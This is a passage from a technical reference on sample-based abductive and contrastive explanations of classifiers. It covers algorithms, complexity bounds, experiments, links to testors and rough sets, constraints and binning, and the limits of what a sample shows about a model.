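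The sample need not contain the instance, but Cooper and Amgoud require it to include every class. Otherwise, all the rows could have the same prediction as the instance. The empty set would then pass the test, and no set of features would count as a CXp.

### The seven-row sample

The sample for the running example consists of these seven inputs:

| Row ($x_1x_2x_3x_4$) | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 |
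| 0010 | 0 |
| 0011 | 0 |
| 0110 | 0 |
| 1000 | 1 |
| 1100 | 1 |
| 1111 | 1 |

The instance is still 1111. To test $\{1\}$, the program looks for rows with $x_1 = 1$. It finds 1000, 1100 and 1111, all with the prediction 1, so $\{1\}$ is a WAXp on the sample, although 1001 refutes it over the whole feature space. To test $\{2\}$, the program looks for rows with $x_2 = 1$. One of them, 0110, has the prediction 0, so $\{2\}$ is not a WAXp on the sample.

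Testing sets one at a time is unnecessary, because a single table contains everything needed to find all the explanations. Only rows with a different prediction can be counterexamples, so Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martínez drop the others. They then mark with a 1 each feature on which a remaining row differs from the instance:

| Row | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Difference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
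| 0000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $\{1,2,3,4\}$ |
| 0010 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | $\{1,2,4\}$ |
| 0011 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $\{1,2\}$ |
| 0110 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $\{1,4\}$ |

Each difference set is a WCXp, because changing exactly those features turns 1111 into a row with prediction 0. The first two sets contain $\{1,2\}$, so they are not minimal. The CXps on the sample are therefore $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,4\}$.

The AXps are the minimal sets that share at least one feature with each CXp. Feature 1 is enough by itself, and a set without it needs both features 2 and 4. The AXps on the sample are therefore $\{1\}$ and $\{2,4\}$, while over the whole feature space they are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,4\}$.

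Deleting the rows 1000 and 1100 would not change any of the explanations. This matters when one class is rare. Suppose a fraud detector flags one payment in a thousand, and the sample contains a million payments. An explanation of why the detector flagged a payment is checked against the 999,000 payments it let through. An explanation of why it let a payment through is checked against only the 1,000 it flagged, which is a much weaker test.

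### Listing the contrastive explanations

A sample with $n$ rows has at most $n$ CXps, because every CXp is the difference set of some row, meaning the set of features on which that row differs from the instance. If $Y$ is a CXp, some row with another prediction differs from the instance only within $Y$. The difference set of that row is a WCXp contained in $Y$, and since $Y$ is minimal, it must equal $Y$.

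A prediction can have far more CXps over the feature space than over a sample. Consider a classifier that predicts 1 when most of its 21 binary features are 1. Overturning its prediction for the input with 21 ones requires changing at least 11 features, and any 11 will do, so there are 352,716 CXps. A sample of 1,000 rows gives at most 1,000.

To find all CXps, the 2025 algorithm compares every difference set with every other and keeps those that do not contain a smaller one. With up to $n$ sets of up to $m$ features, this takes $O(mn^2)$ time. Finding just one CXp takes a single pass. The algorithm starts with the first difference set as its candidate and replaces the candidate whenever it finds a proper subset of it. In the example, it starts with $\{1,2,3,4\}$, moves to $\{1,2,4\}$ and then to $\{1,2\}$, and keeps $\{1,2\}$ because $\{1,4\}$ is not a subset of it. It does not need to go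 back to earlier rows, because a set that was not a proper subset of an earlier, larger candidate cannot be a proper subset of the final one.

The list of CXps is short and quick to compute, so it is the natural starting point for other questions about a sample. Explainers that work on the whole feature space often alternate between searching for AXps and CXps, using each new explanation of one kind to guide the search for the other. For samples, Létoffé and colleagues instead list all CXps first and derive the rest from them.

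### Finding one abductive explanation

Cooper and Amgoud find an AXp with the deletion algorithm, testing each candidate set against the sample instead of calling a solver. The algorithm makes $m$ tests of $O(mn)$ steps each, for a total of $O(m^2n)$. Most of this work is repeated, since consecutive tests differ by only one feature.

Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martínez avoid the repetition by keeping a counter for each row of the difference table. The counter tracks how many fixed features differ between the row and the instance. When it reaches 0, the row matches the instance on every fixed feature and is a counterexample.

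At the start, all features are fixed, so each counter equals the size of the row's difference set. To free a feature, the algorithm goes down that feature's column and subtracts 1 from the counter of every row marked with a 1. If a counter reaches 0, the algorithm keeps the feature fixed and restores the counters. For the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the counters change as follows:

| Feature to remove | 0000 | 0010 | 0011 | 0110 | Decision |
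|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | remove 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | keep 2 and restore |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | remove 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | keep 4 |

The result is $\{2,4\}$. With the order 2, 3, 4, 1, the algorithm can free the first three features and returns $\{1\}$.

The algorithm visits each cell of the table at most twice, once to subtract and once to restore, so the total time is $O(mn)$. For 250 features and a million rows, this reduces up to 62.5 billion steps to a few hundred million. Finding an AXp on a sample therefore takes about as long as testing a single set. The paper calls the algorithm optimal because building the difference table already takes $O(mn)$ time.

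*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* gives time bounds for several other tasks, which the running example can illustrate:

| Task | Published time bound | Result for 1111 on the sample |
|---|---|---|
| All CXps | $O(mn^2)$ | $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,4\}$ |
| One CXp | $O(mn)$ | $\{1,2\}$ |
| A smallest CXp | $O(mn^2)$ | $\{1,2\}$ or $\{1,4\}$ |
| One AXp | $O(mn)$ | $\{1\}$ or $\{2,4\}$ |
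| Relevant features (in at least one AXp) | $O(mn^2)$ | 1, 2 and 4 |
| Features in every AXp | $O(mn^2)$ | none |
| Features in every CXp | $O(mn^2)$ | 1 |

The last three tasks use the duality between the two kinds of explanation. A feature is in at least one AXp exactly when it is in at least one CXp, so the list of CXps shows which features are relevant. A feature is in every AXp exactly when it is a CXp by itself.

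Three of the $O(mn^2)$ bounds can be lowered to $O(mn)$, because these tasks need only one pass through the difference table and not the list of CXps. A smallest CXp is the difference set of the row that differs from the instance on the fewest features, since no smaller difference set exists that could be a proper subset of it. A feature is in every AXp exactly when some row differs from the instance on that feature alone. A feature is in every CXp exactly when it is marked with a 1 in every row of the table. Of the seven tasks, only listing all CXps and finding the relevant features require comparing rows with one another.

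### Smallest explanations and complete lists

Finding a smallest AXp is still hard when explanations are checked against a sample, because deciding whether an AXp with at most $k$ features exists is NP-complete.

The proof uses the set covering problem, known since the 1970s to be NP-complete. Suppose a city wants to build as few fire stations as possible but needs one near every district. Each district becomes a row, and each possible site becomes a feature. A district's row differs from the instance on exactly the features whose sites are near that district. A set of features is then a WAXp if it includes at least one difference from every row, which means that the corresponding sites serve every district. A smallest AXp is therefore a smallest choice of sites. Every set covering problem can be translated this way, so a polynomial-time algorithm for finding smallest AXps would solve them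 all in polynomial time.

In practice, a solver can handle the problem. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martínez translate it into maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), in which a solver must satisfy all "hard" constraints and as many "soft" ones as possible. A variable $p_i$ is true if feature $i$ belongs to the explanation. For the running example, the constraints are

$$\text{hard: } (p_1 \vee p_2),\ (p_1 \vee p_4) \qquad \text{soft: } \neg p_1,\ \neg p_2,\ \neg p_3,\ \neg p_4.$$

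Each hard constraint requires a feature from one CXp, and each soft constraint favors leaving out a feature. Making only $p_1$ true satisfies both hard constraints and violates one soft constraint, so the smallest AXp is $\{1\}$. The solver uses only the sample, so it needs no encoding of the classifier.

Listing all AXps in a reasonable time can be impossible simply because there are too many. Suppose $m$ is even and the difference sets are $\{1,2\}$, $\{3,4\}$, $\{5,6\}$ and so on. An AXp must contain exactly one feature from each pair, and the choices are independent, so there are $2^{m/2}$ AXps. Ten features and five such rows give 32 AXps, while 100 features and 50 such rows give about $10^{15}$.

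A fairer measure of running time uses the combined length of the input and output. By this measure, the best general guarantee comes from Fredman and Khachiyan's 1996 algorithm, whose running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. But few people would read thousands of AXps for one prediction. The 50 CXps contain the same information as the $10^{15}$ AXps, and it is easy to see from them which features are relevant. A user who wants several AXps can use the MaxSAT solver to generate them in order of size and stop after the first few.

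### Running times on thirty datasets

Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martínez timed their algorithms on 30 real-world datasets with between 1,000 and more than a million rows and between 10 and 250 features. They explained ten random instances from each dataset and averaged the times. The computer had a laptop processor and 16 GB of memory. On the slowest dataset for each task, the averages were:

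| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| One CXp | 16.3 s |
| All CXps | 31,176 s |
| One AXp, from the CXps | 71.3 s |
| A smallest AXp, from the CXps | 66.8 s |
| 10,000 AXps, from the CXps | 139.2 s |
| Relevant features and features in every AXp or CXp, from the CXps | 1.12 s |

Listing all CXps took over 250 seconds on only seven of the thirty datasets, but it took more than eight and a half hours on the slowest. The last four tasks start from this list, and their times exclude the time spent producing it. Someone starting from the raw data may therefore wait hours for the list before running a task that takes about a minute.

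This wait is avoidable for a single AXp, because the counter algorithm also works directly on the difference sets. Skipping the list of CXps is probably better in that case, but the experiment did not time this, so the 71.3 seconds do not measure the $O(mn)$ method from start to finish.

The slowest task in the experiment has a polynomial-time algorithm, but it needs a quadratic number of comparisons, which takes a long time with a million rows. Finding a smallest AXp is NP-hard, yet it took about a minute once the CXps were known, apparently because the covering problems that arise from real data are much easier than the worst case. Solvers for random forests also benefit from ordinary problems being easier than the worst case.

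The experiment also explained datasets rather than classifiers. The classes came with the data, and no model made any predictions. According to the paper, sampling a model instead would not have changed how the algorithms work. The running times are good evidence that the computation is feasible for large tables. But because there was no model to test the explanations against, the experiment does not show how often an explanation from a sample is also true of a model.

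### Polynomial in the number of rows

The $O(mn)$ check decides the WAXp predicate over a sample in polynomial time, whatever the model, which proves the second premise in the argument for samples. But the bound grows with $n$, and the $n$ required depends on how much of the feature space the sample must represent.

With 20 binary features, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a million different rows cover about 95% of the feature space. With 40, the same million rows cover about one input in a million. With 250, the largest number of features in the experiment, they would cover about one in $10^{69}$ even if every feature were binary. To cover a constant share of the space, the sample has to double with each additional binary feature, which doubles the time for the check and quadruples the time for listing all CXps. Both times are then exponential in $m$.

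The "co-NP-complete" and "polynomial" results are also hard to compare directly because they use different measures of problem size. The result for the feature space uses the length of the model's description, and the result for a sample uses the number of entries in a table. A formula with 100 binary features can fit on one line, but no computer could store a table of its output for every possible input. The check over the feature space would also be polynomial if we measured it by the size of that table.

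Checking an explanation against a sample lets the user control how long the check takes. A bank with 100,000 past applications and 250 features can check an explanation in a fraction of a second, and replacing its model with one a thousand times larger would not slow down the check. A solver's running time, by contrast, depends on the model and is hard to predict. The bank can also collect more rows whenever it has time for a more thorough test. However, the only guarantee is that the check will finish quickly for the rows someone has chosen to include.

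### Exact values and thresholds

To check an explanation against a sample, we must decide when a row agrees with the instance. The 2025 algorithms count two values as agreeing only if they are exactly equal. This is reasonable for features with a few categories but works badly for numbers. Suppose a refused applicant earns £41,237 a year and nobody with an approved loan earns exactly that amount. Income alone is then an AXp on the sample, with the rule "if income is £41,237, the prediction is refusal". No row contradicts the rule, but it may apply to nobody else in the data.

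Some of the 30 datasets contained real-valued features. Features that occur in every CXp, each of which is an AXp by itself, were removed before the search for smallest AXps. For numerical features, the paper suggests discretisation, which divides the range into intervals and treats values in the same interval as equal. The explanation then depends on the choice of boundaries.

Another approach is to choose the boundaries while searching for the explanation. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, look for rules whose conditions are thresholds, such as "credit history of less than five years". The instance must satisfy every condition, and no row with another prediction may satisfy them all. They call such a rule globally consistent, where "globally" means across the whole dataset, not the whole feature space. Like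 the sample-based check, their method needs only the data and the model's predictions for it.

Rudin and Shaposhnik also consider a rule's support, which is the number of rows it applies to. In the running example, $\{1\}$ applies to 1000, 1100 and 1111, so its support is 3. The other AXp, $\{2,4\}$, applies only to the instance, so its support is 1. Both pass the check, and the definition of an AXp does not depend on support. Rudin and Shaposhnik prefer rules with large support, because such rules inspire more confidence and are less likely to reflect accidents of the data. One of their integer programming algorithms minimises the number of conditions, and another balances that number against support. For large datasets, they suggest a faster, approximate greedy method that repeatedly adds the condition that excludes the most remaining rows with a different prediction.

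Rudin and Shaposhnik tested their method on credit-risk data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) quotes one of the resulting rules: all 594 people with an external risk score of at most 63 and an average account age of at most 48 months were predicted to default. A loan applicant can understand this rule far more easily than a list of exact values. In the published version of their work (2023), Rudin and Shaposhnik report that their algorithms produce short rules for several credit-risk models within seconds.

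The 2019 working paper by Rudin and Shaposhnik already proves that finding the rule with the fewest conditions is NP-hard, by translating set covering into that problem. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2025) uses essentially the same translation to show that smallest explanations are hard to find, but describes the earlier work as using set covering without analysing the problem's complexity. The 2025 paper adds results on which tasks take only polynomial time, including finding one AXp that is minimal but not necessarily smallest.

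Rudin and Shaposhnik call their rules "summary-explanations" rather than just "explanations". Suppose that, in some dataset, a model predicts default for everyone with less than five years of credit history. This rule is true of the data whether or not the model uses the length of credit history. The model might use only age, and the people with short histories might all be young. A rule that passes the check summarises the predictions in the sample, but its features need not be the ones the model used.

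### Earlier work on the same computations

Researchers compared the rows of a table in this way long before work on explaining machine-learning models began. Yablonskii and Cheguis introduced testors in 1955 to find faults in electrical circuits. In a table of objects with known classes, a testor is a set of features such that any two objects that agree on all of them belong to the same class. A testor is typical if removing any of its features would stop it from being a testor.

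Rough set theory, which Pawlak introduced in 1982, has a similar concept, the reduct, which is a minimal set of features that preserves the distinctions between classes. In 1992 Skowron and Rauszer described the discernibility matrix, which lists the features on which each pair of objects differs. The difference table for the running example is the part of such a matrix that concerns one instance.

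Logical analysis of data goes back to a 1988 paper by Crama, Hammer and Ibaraki on partially defined Boolean functions, which are true-or-false functions whose values are known for only some inputs. A sample of a classifier with binary features and two classes is such a function. The central concept in logical analysis of data is the pattern, a combination of feature values that occurs in at least one row of one class and in no row of the other. An AXp for an instance in the sample, together with the instance's values, is a pattern that would also match a row of the other class if any one of its conditions were removed.

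Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martínez acknowledge that their algorithms for finding one or all CXps have equivalents in all three traditions. They claim novelty only for their AXp algorithms and their complexity results.

A testor or reduct has to distinguish every pair of objects from different classes, while an AXp has to distinguish only the instance from the rows with other predictions, so it can be much shorter. In the seven-row sample, $\{1\}$ is the only typical testor. The set $\{2,4\}$ separates 1111 from every row with prediction 0, but it does not separate 1000 from 0000, so it is an AXp for 1111 but not a testor. In the complete table of sixteen inputs, the only testor is the set of all four features, because for each feature, two inputs differ only in that feature and receive different predictions.

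The older literature also covers inconsistent tables, in which two applicants with identical entries had different outcomes. This can happen when the classes come from records. If one of the two applicants is the instance, the other's difference set is empty. No set of features can then separate them, so the instance has no AXp. Rudin and Shaposhnik point out that this inconsistency cannot occur if the classes are a model's predictions, because a function gives identical inputs the same output.

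When a table is inconsistent, meaning that some objects with identical feature values belong to different classes, even closely related definitions can give different results. In *Are Reducts and Typical Testors the Same?*, Lazo-Cortés, Martínez-Trinidad and colleagues show that typical testors and reducts coincide whenever the table is consistent. Under one common definition, a reduct preserves every distinction that the full set of features can make between pairs of objects from different classes, and these reducts coincide with typical testors even in inconsistent tables. Under another common definition, a reduct preserves the set of objects whose feature values determine their class, and these reducts can differ from typical testors when the table is inconsistent. For an inconsistent medical dataset with 80 objects and 22 features, the paper reports 26 typical testors and 70 reducts of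 the second kind.

These connections make decades of algorithms available for computing explanations. *On the Relation between the Concepts of Irreducible Testor and Minimal Transversal* (Alba-Cabrera, Godoy-Calderon and colleagues) relates typical testors to minimal transversals, the hypergraph term for minimal hitting sets. Listing the AXps of a sample is the same computation as listing minimal transversals. Existing testor software can do this with a table that has the instance as the only member of one class and all the rows with other predictions as the second class. A testor of this table only has to separate the instance from those rows, so its typical testors are exactly the AXps on the sample.

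## Where the sample comes from

The row-by-row check works on any table of inputs and classes, but the explanation depends on how the inputs are chosen and how their classes are obtained.

### Three sources

The simplest source is a fixed dataset, such as the training data or a bank's past applications. If each row already has a class, nobody needs access to the model. Otherwise, someone has to run the model once on every row. The bank can then use the same table to explain any of its decisions. The explanation covers only the recorded applicants, and only rows that match the instance on every feature in a proposed set can refute that set. With 20 independent binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, a set of ten features matches about one row in a thousand, so a dataset of 100,000 rows tests the set on only about 100.

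A second source is queries near the instance. A program changes some of the instance's features, submits the altered inputs to the model and records the predictions, as LIME does. This requires permission to query the model but no knowledge of its internals. For the instance 1111, changing one feature at a time gives 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110. The classifier assigns 0 only to 1011, so the only AXp on these four inputs is $\{2\}$, which is not even a WAXp on the seven-row sample. This explanation covers only single-feature changes to this instance, and another instance needs new queries. Existing tools can also supply such samples, as when Létoffé and colleagues recorded the inputs that SHAP sampled and reused them to check explanations.

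The third source is fresh queries that hold the proposed features fixed and vary the rest, which is how Anchors tests a candidate. To test $\{1\}$ for 1111, a program sets $x_1 = 1$ and draws the other values at random. The classifier predicts 0 for three of the eight possible inputs, so ten draws have about a 99% chance of finding a counterexample. The seven-row sample contains none of the three. Every query tests the proposed set, but a different set needs new queries. With 250 features and 1,000 queries per test, the deletion algorithm needs 250,000 queries for one explanation. A successful test covers only the inputs drawn, and the number of draws needed depends on how rare a counterexample the user is willing to miss.

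A sample can also combine training data with queries, as *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* mentions. For example, a bank could first use its records to eliminate most candidate sets, then use queries to check the few that remain.

### Labels and predictions

Training data comes with labels, the classes that the model is supposed to learn, which may differ from the model's predictions. Létoffé and colleagues allow training data as a sample but require the recorded class of each row to equal the model's prediction. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* uses a looser definition, in which the class can also be "ascribed" to the row.

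An explanation of the data can be false of the model even when labels and predictions agree on every row. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martínez trained a decision tree on the seven rows of the running example. The tree predicts 1 if $x_1 = 1$ and 0 otherwise, which matches all seven labels. Its only AXp for 1111 over the feature space is $\{1\}$. The set $\{2,4\}$ passes the check on all seven rows but is false of the tree, which predicts 0 on 0101.

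The original classifier, whose sixteen predictions are known, also matches the seven labels. For that classifier, $\{2,4\}$ is correct and $\{1\}$ is false. Each of the two AXps on the sample is therefore true of one model and false of the other, and the seven rows don't show which model someone is using.

The three researchers draw a different conclusion from the tree. They point out that a learning algorithm has to make assumptions about inputs outside the sample, that these assumptions may be wrong, and that sample-based explanations avoid them. This is an advantage for someone studying the process that produced the labels. But an applicant refused by the tree wants to know about the tree, which still makes its prediction on 0101 even if that prediction is wrong.

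Labels and predictions often differ. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained three types of model on 62 versions of public datasets. Average test accuracies were between 76% and 80%, so on average the label differed from the model's prediction in at least a fifth of the test rows. Using labels for such rows produces false counterexamples when a row has a different label but the same prediction as the instance being explained, and misses real ones when the label is the same but the prediction differs.

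Suppose two more records arrive after the tree is trained. The tree misclassifies both 1010, which has label 0, and 0101, which has label 1.

| Classes used for 1010 and 0101 | AXps for 1111 on the nine rows |
|---|---|
| Labels (0 and 1) | $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,4\}$, $\{2,4\}$ |
| The tree's predictions (1 and 0) | $\{1\}$, $\{2,3,4\}$ |

With labels, the check rejects the tree's true explanation and accepts $\{2,4\}$, which is false of the tree. With predictions, it accepts $\{1\}$ and rejects $\{2,4\}$. It also accepts the false explanation $\{2,3,4\}$, but only because 0111 is missing from the sample.

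Duplicate rows with conflicting labels can also lengthen an instance's explanations, even if the instance is not one of them. Suppose 100 applicants in the seven-row example share the input 1000, and 99 of them have the label 1. The one remaining applicant is enough to refute $\{1\}$, and the AXps become $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$, $\{1,4\}$ and $\{2,4\}$. Taking the majority label would restore $\{1\}$ but erase a record that may be correct.

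Using the model's predictions removes the conflict, unless they come from different versions of the model or the table lacks a column that the model uses.

### The case for realistic inputs

A bank that can query its model could still prefer to check explanations against recorded applicants, because they are all real. The full feature space includes impossible inputs, which can make explanations longer than necessary.

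*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) describes a company that invites graduates to interviews based on four courses they may have taken. One student took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic or knowledge representation. Over the full feature space, the only AXp for her invitation is that she took probability, took artificial intelligence, and did not take logic. But the school requires probability for the artificial intelligence course. Once the explainer takes this rule into account, the fact that she took probability is superfluous.

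Some constraints come from how engineers encode the data. A common encoding replaces the month of birth with twelve binary features, exactly one of which is 1. The feature space then includes impossible inputs, such as a person born in both March and June. An explainer should skip these inputs, because treating them as members of another class turns them into counterexamples and lengthens the explanation. In an example with data from a head-injury trial, Gorji and Rubin obtained a reason with three conditions when they skipped impossible inputs. When they treated those inputs as members of the other class, they obtained a reason with a condition on every category of every categorical variable.

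Constraints affect the two kinds of explanation in opposite ways. An AXp over the full feature space remains sufficient when there are fewer inputs to check, and some of its features may become unnecessary. A CXp needs an input with a different prediction, which a constraint may rule out.

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000. It predicts a lower income for a separated man whose household role is "not in family". Changing his marital status to "married" reverses the prediction, so marital status alone is a CXp. But a background rule excludes married men with that household role, so both features have to change, for instance to "married" and "husband".

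Yu and colleagues also measured the effect on models trained on the full census dataset, using rules they had extracted from the data. The table shows the average number of features in the smallest explanations:

| Model | AXp, no rules | AXp, with rules | CXp, no rules | CXp, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Boosted trees | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
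| Binarised neural network | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |

Abductive explanations shrank by between 43% and 60%. Contrastive explanations grew, but the changes they describe no longer violate the rules.

### Explanations under constraints

Cooper and Amgoud start from a set of constraints $\mathcal{C}$ and call an input feasible if it satisfies all of them, written $\mathcal{C}(x)$. A set $X$ is a WAXp under constraints if

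$$\forall (x \in \mathbb{F}).\ \Big[\mathcal{C}(x) \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \big(\kappa(x) = c\big).$$

An AXp under constraints is still a WAXp that stops being one if any feature is removed. For example, take a classifier with two features, sex and pregnancy, that predicts 1 for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. It predicts 0 for a man who is not pregnant. Over the full feature space, his AXp contains both features, because the classifier would predict 1 for a pregnant man. If the constraints exclude pregnant men, his sex alone is an AXp.

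Cooper and Amgoud argue that excluding impossible inputs is not enough. For a pregnant woman, the same classifier has two AXps under constraints, "she is a woman" and "she is pregnant". The second is redundant because every pregnant person in this feature space is a woman, and the first explanation already covers all women. There can be a huge number of redundant explanations. Suppose a classifier outputs feature 21, and a constraint makes this feature 1 exactly when at least ten of the other twenty are 1. If all 21 features are 1, any ten of the first twenty form an AXp under the constraint. This gives 184,756 AXps that don't include feature 21, the only feature the classifier reads.

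Cooper and Amgoud remove these redundancies by comparing coverage, the set of feasible inputs that match an explanation. A WAXp under constraints is a coverage-based explanation if no other such WAXp covers all the same inputs and more. In the two examples, only "she is a woman" and feature 21 remain. A *minimal* coverage-based explanation also has no unnecessary features, and a *preferred* one is a single representative of all minimal explanations with the same coverage.

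The constraints add little difficulty, because an explainer can include them in the formula it passes to the solver. Comparing coverage is harder. To confirm that no WAXp covers more, an explainer has to rule out every alternative set, and rejecting one can require a search for a counterexample. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this test is $\Pi_2^p$-complete, and researchers believe $\Pi_2^p$ is harder than co-NP.

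On a sample with $n$ rows and $m$ features, the test takes $O(mn^2)$ time, and finding a coverage-based explanation takes $O(m^2n^2)$. Both are polynomial, but with 250 features and 100,000 rows, the second bound is about $6 \times 10^{14}$ steps.

### Impossible inputs and missing ones

Perturbed inputs can easily violate constraints between features. A program that changes features independently will produce records of pregnant men and of students who skipped a required course. If the model classifies such a record differently from the original input, it becomes a counterexample to the explanation, even though no real person could match it. A program can discard these records only if someone has written down the constraints.

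A dataset has the opposite problem, because the check treats every missing input as impossible, including rare but real ones. In the seven-row sample, every row with $x_2 = x_4 = 1$ also has $x_1 = 1$, but only because 0101 and 0111 are missing. The method compares coverage on the sample, where $\{2,4\}$ covers one row and $\{1\}$ covers that row and two more. It therefore discards $\{2,4\}$ as redundant and keeps $\{1\}$, although only $\{2,4\}$ is a correct explanation for the original classifier.

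Yu and colleagues' approach lies between the two. They use a solver to check all inputs that satisfy rules learned from the training data, so the explanation also covers many inputs outside the dataset. The rules hold for every training row and were on average more than 99% accurate on test rows. But the method extracted about 2,000 rules per dataset. If each of 2,000 rules fails on 1% of new rows, the average new row violates 20, although the violations may be concentrated in a few unusual rows. A single violation would be enough to exclude a real person from the check. Yu and colleagues suggest dropping rules that prove inaccurate on held-out data. They also list the rules each explanation depends on, so that a person can reject an explanation based on a dubious rule.

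Constraints that follow from a definition or an encoding are safer than learned ones, but even they may not hold for the inputs a deployed model receives. A clerk can create an impossible input by ticking the wrong box, and the model will still classify the form, although Gorji and Rubin assume that such inputs never appear. For an applicant with a correct form, excluding impossible inputs shortens the explanation and loses nothing. An auditor who wants to know how the model handles faulty forms should include impossible inputs.

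### Continuous features and bins

With continuous features, almost no two rows have exactly the same value, so a single exact income can count as an explanation just because no other row has that income. Querying the model on new inputs avoids this problem, since a program can hold the income at that value while it varies the other features. For a fixed dataset, the usual remedy is discretisation, which divides each feature's range into intervals, or bins, and treats values in the same bin as equal.

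The choice of bins can change the explanation completely. Suppose a model refuses an applicant with an income of £24,000 and debts of £9,000, and the sample contains three approved applicants:

| Income | Debts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| £22,000 | £3,000 | approved |
| £29,000 | £8,000 | approved |
| £38,000 | £2,000 | approved |

Different boundaries give these AXps for the refusal:

| Income boundaries | Debt boundary | AXps |
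|---|---|---|
| none (exact values) | none (exact values) | {income}, {debts} |
| £25,000 | £5,000 | {income, debts} |
| £25,000 | £8,500 | {debts} |
| £23,000 and £25,000 | £5,000 | {income} |
| £30,000 | £5,000 | none |

In the second row of this table, the applicant shares an income bin with the first approved applicant and a debt bin with the second, so both features are necessary. Raising the debt boundary to £8,500 separates her from all three by debts alone. Adding an income boundary at £23,000 puts her in an income bin of her own, which brings back the problem with exact values. In the last row, she shares both bins with the approved applicant with £29,000, so no set of features can separate them. Such a conflict can arise even if all the classes are predictions of one model, because the model uses the exact amounts and the check uses only the bins.

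These conflicts cannot occur if the model uses the binned values. Yu and colleagues divided numeric features into four, five or six intervals before training, so the models took the bins as input. For a decision tree or forest trained on exact numbers, an engineer can use the model's thresholds as bin boundaries. Two inputs in the same bins then get the same result on every threshold test, and so the same prediction. But this requires access to the model's internals, and a large forest may have so many thresholds that few rows share the same bins.

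## What a check on a sample shows about the model

Even if a bank avoids wrong labels and badly chosen bins, its sample will leave out most of the feature space. The third premise of the argument for samples is that an explanation valid on the sample is rigorous despite this gap. A successful check on the sample does prove something about the model for contrastive explanations, but usually not for abductive ones.

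### Results that carry over to the model

To show that $Y$ is a WCXp on the sample, a program finds a row that differs from the instance only within $Y$ and has another prediction. This row is also an input in the feature space, so it proves that $Y$ is a WCXp of the model. A WAXp, by contrast, is a claim about every matching input, and the program has looked only at those in the sample. If the check fails, however, the result is final, because a counterexample in the sample is also a counterexample in the feature space. In symbols:

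$$\mathrm{WCXp}_S(Y) \Rightarrow \mathrm{WCXp}(Y), \qquad \mathrm{WAXp}(X) \Rightarrow \mathrm{WAXp}_S(X)$$

| Claim | If it passes on the sample | If it fails on the sample |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ is a WAXp | undecided for the model | false of the model |
| $Y$ is a WCXp | true of the model | undecided for the model |

In the running example, $\{1\}$ and $\{2,4\}$ both pass on the seven rows, but $\{1\}$ fails on the missing inputs 1001, 1010 and 1011.

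The CXp $\{1,2\}$, which comes from the row 0011, is also a WCXp of the model. But it shrinks to $\{2\}$ over the feature space, because the model also predicts 0 for the input 1011, which is missing from the sample.

*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* therefore describes sample-based CXps as pessimistic and sample-based AXps as optimistic. As the sample grows, a CXp may turn out to contain unnecessary features, and an AXp may turn out to need more. Adding two rows to the sample shows both effects:

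| Sample | CXps for 1111 | AXps for 1111 |
|---|---|---|
| the seven rows | $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,4\}$ | $\{1\}$, $\{2,4\}$ |
| with 1001 | $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,4\}$, $\{2,3\}$ | $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$, $\{2,4\}$ |
| with 1001 and 1011 | $\{2\}$, $\{1,4\}$ | $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,4\}$ |

With nine rows, both lists are correct, but someone who has only these rows cannot know this, because any of the seven missing inputs might change the lists.

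*Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* (Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier, 2023) proves that every AXp over the feature space contains an AXp on the sample. However, an AXp on the sample can consist entirely of irrelevant features. If the sample contains only 1111, 0000 and 1001, then $\{3\}$ is an AXp for 1111, because both rows with prediction 0 have $x_3 = 0$. But feature 3 is irrelevant, since it appears in no AXp of the model for this instance.

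Minimising an explanation on a sample can therefore make it false. Suppose a solver has proved that $\{1,2\}$ is sufficient, and someone tries to shorten it using the seven rows. The deletion algorithm finds no counterexample among the rows when it frees feature 2, so it returns $\{1\}$. Checking against the sample never rules out a true WAXp, but it can't justify removing a feature from one.

In *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus*, Mencía, Béjar and colleagues point out the same asymmetry. They identify consensus-based explanations as the exception, since these are the only sample-based WAXps certain to be true of the model.

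Because of this asymmetry, a sample is more useful to a refused loan applicant for answering the contrastive question. If the bank's model approved someone who differs from her only in income and debts, then changing those two entries can reverse the decision. The approved record also shows values that would work, while the set {income, debts} only names the features. This proof requires the two applicants to match exactly on every other feature. If they only share an age bin, the approved one might be four years older, and the model might have approved him for that reason.

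### Passing because no row matches

An AXp on the sample can be false for the model even when the sample is large and random. The following example is this reference's own calculation, not a published result. A classifier takes 40 binary features and predicts 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Changing any single feature changes the prediction, so the only WAXp for any instance is the set of all 40 features.

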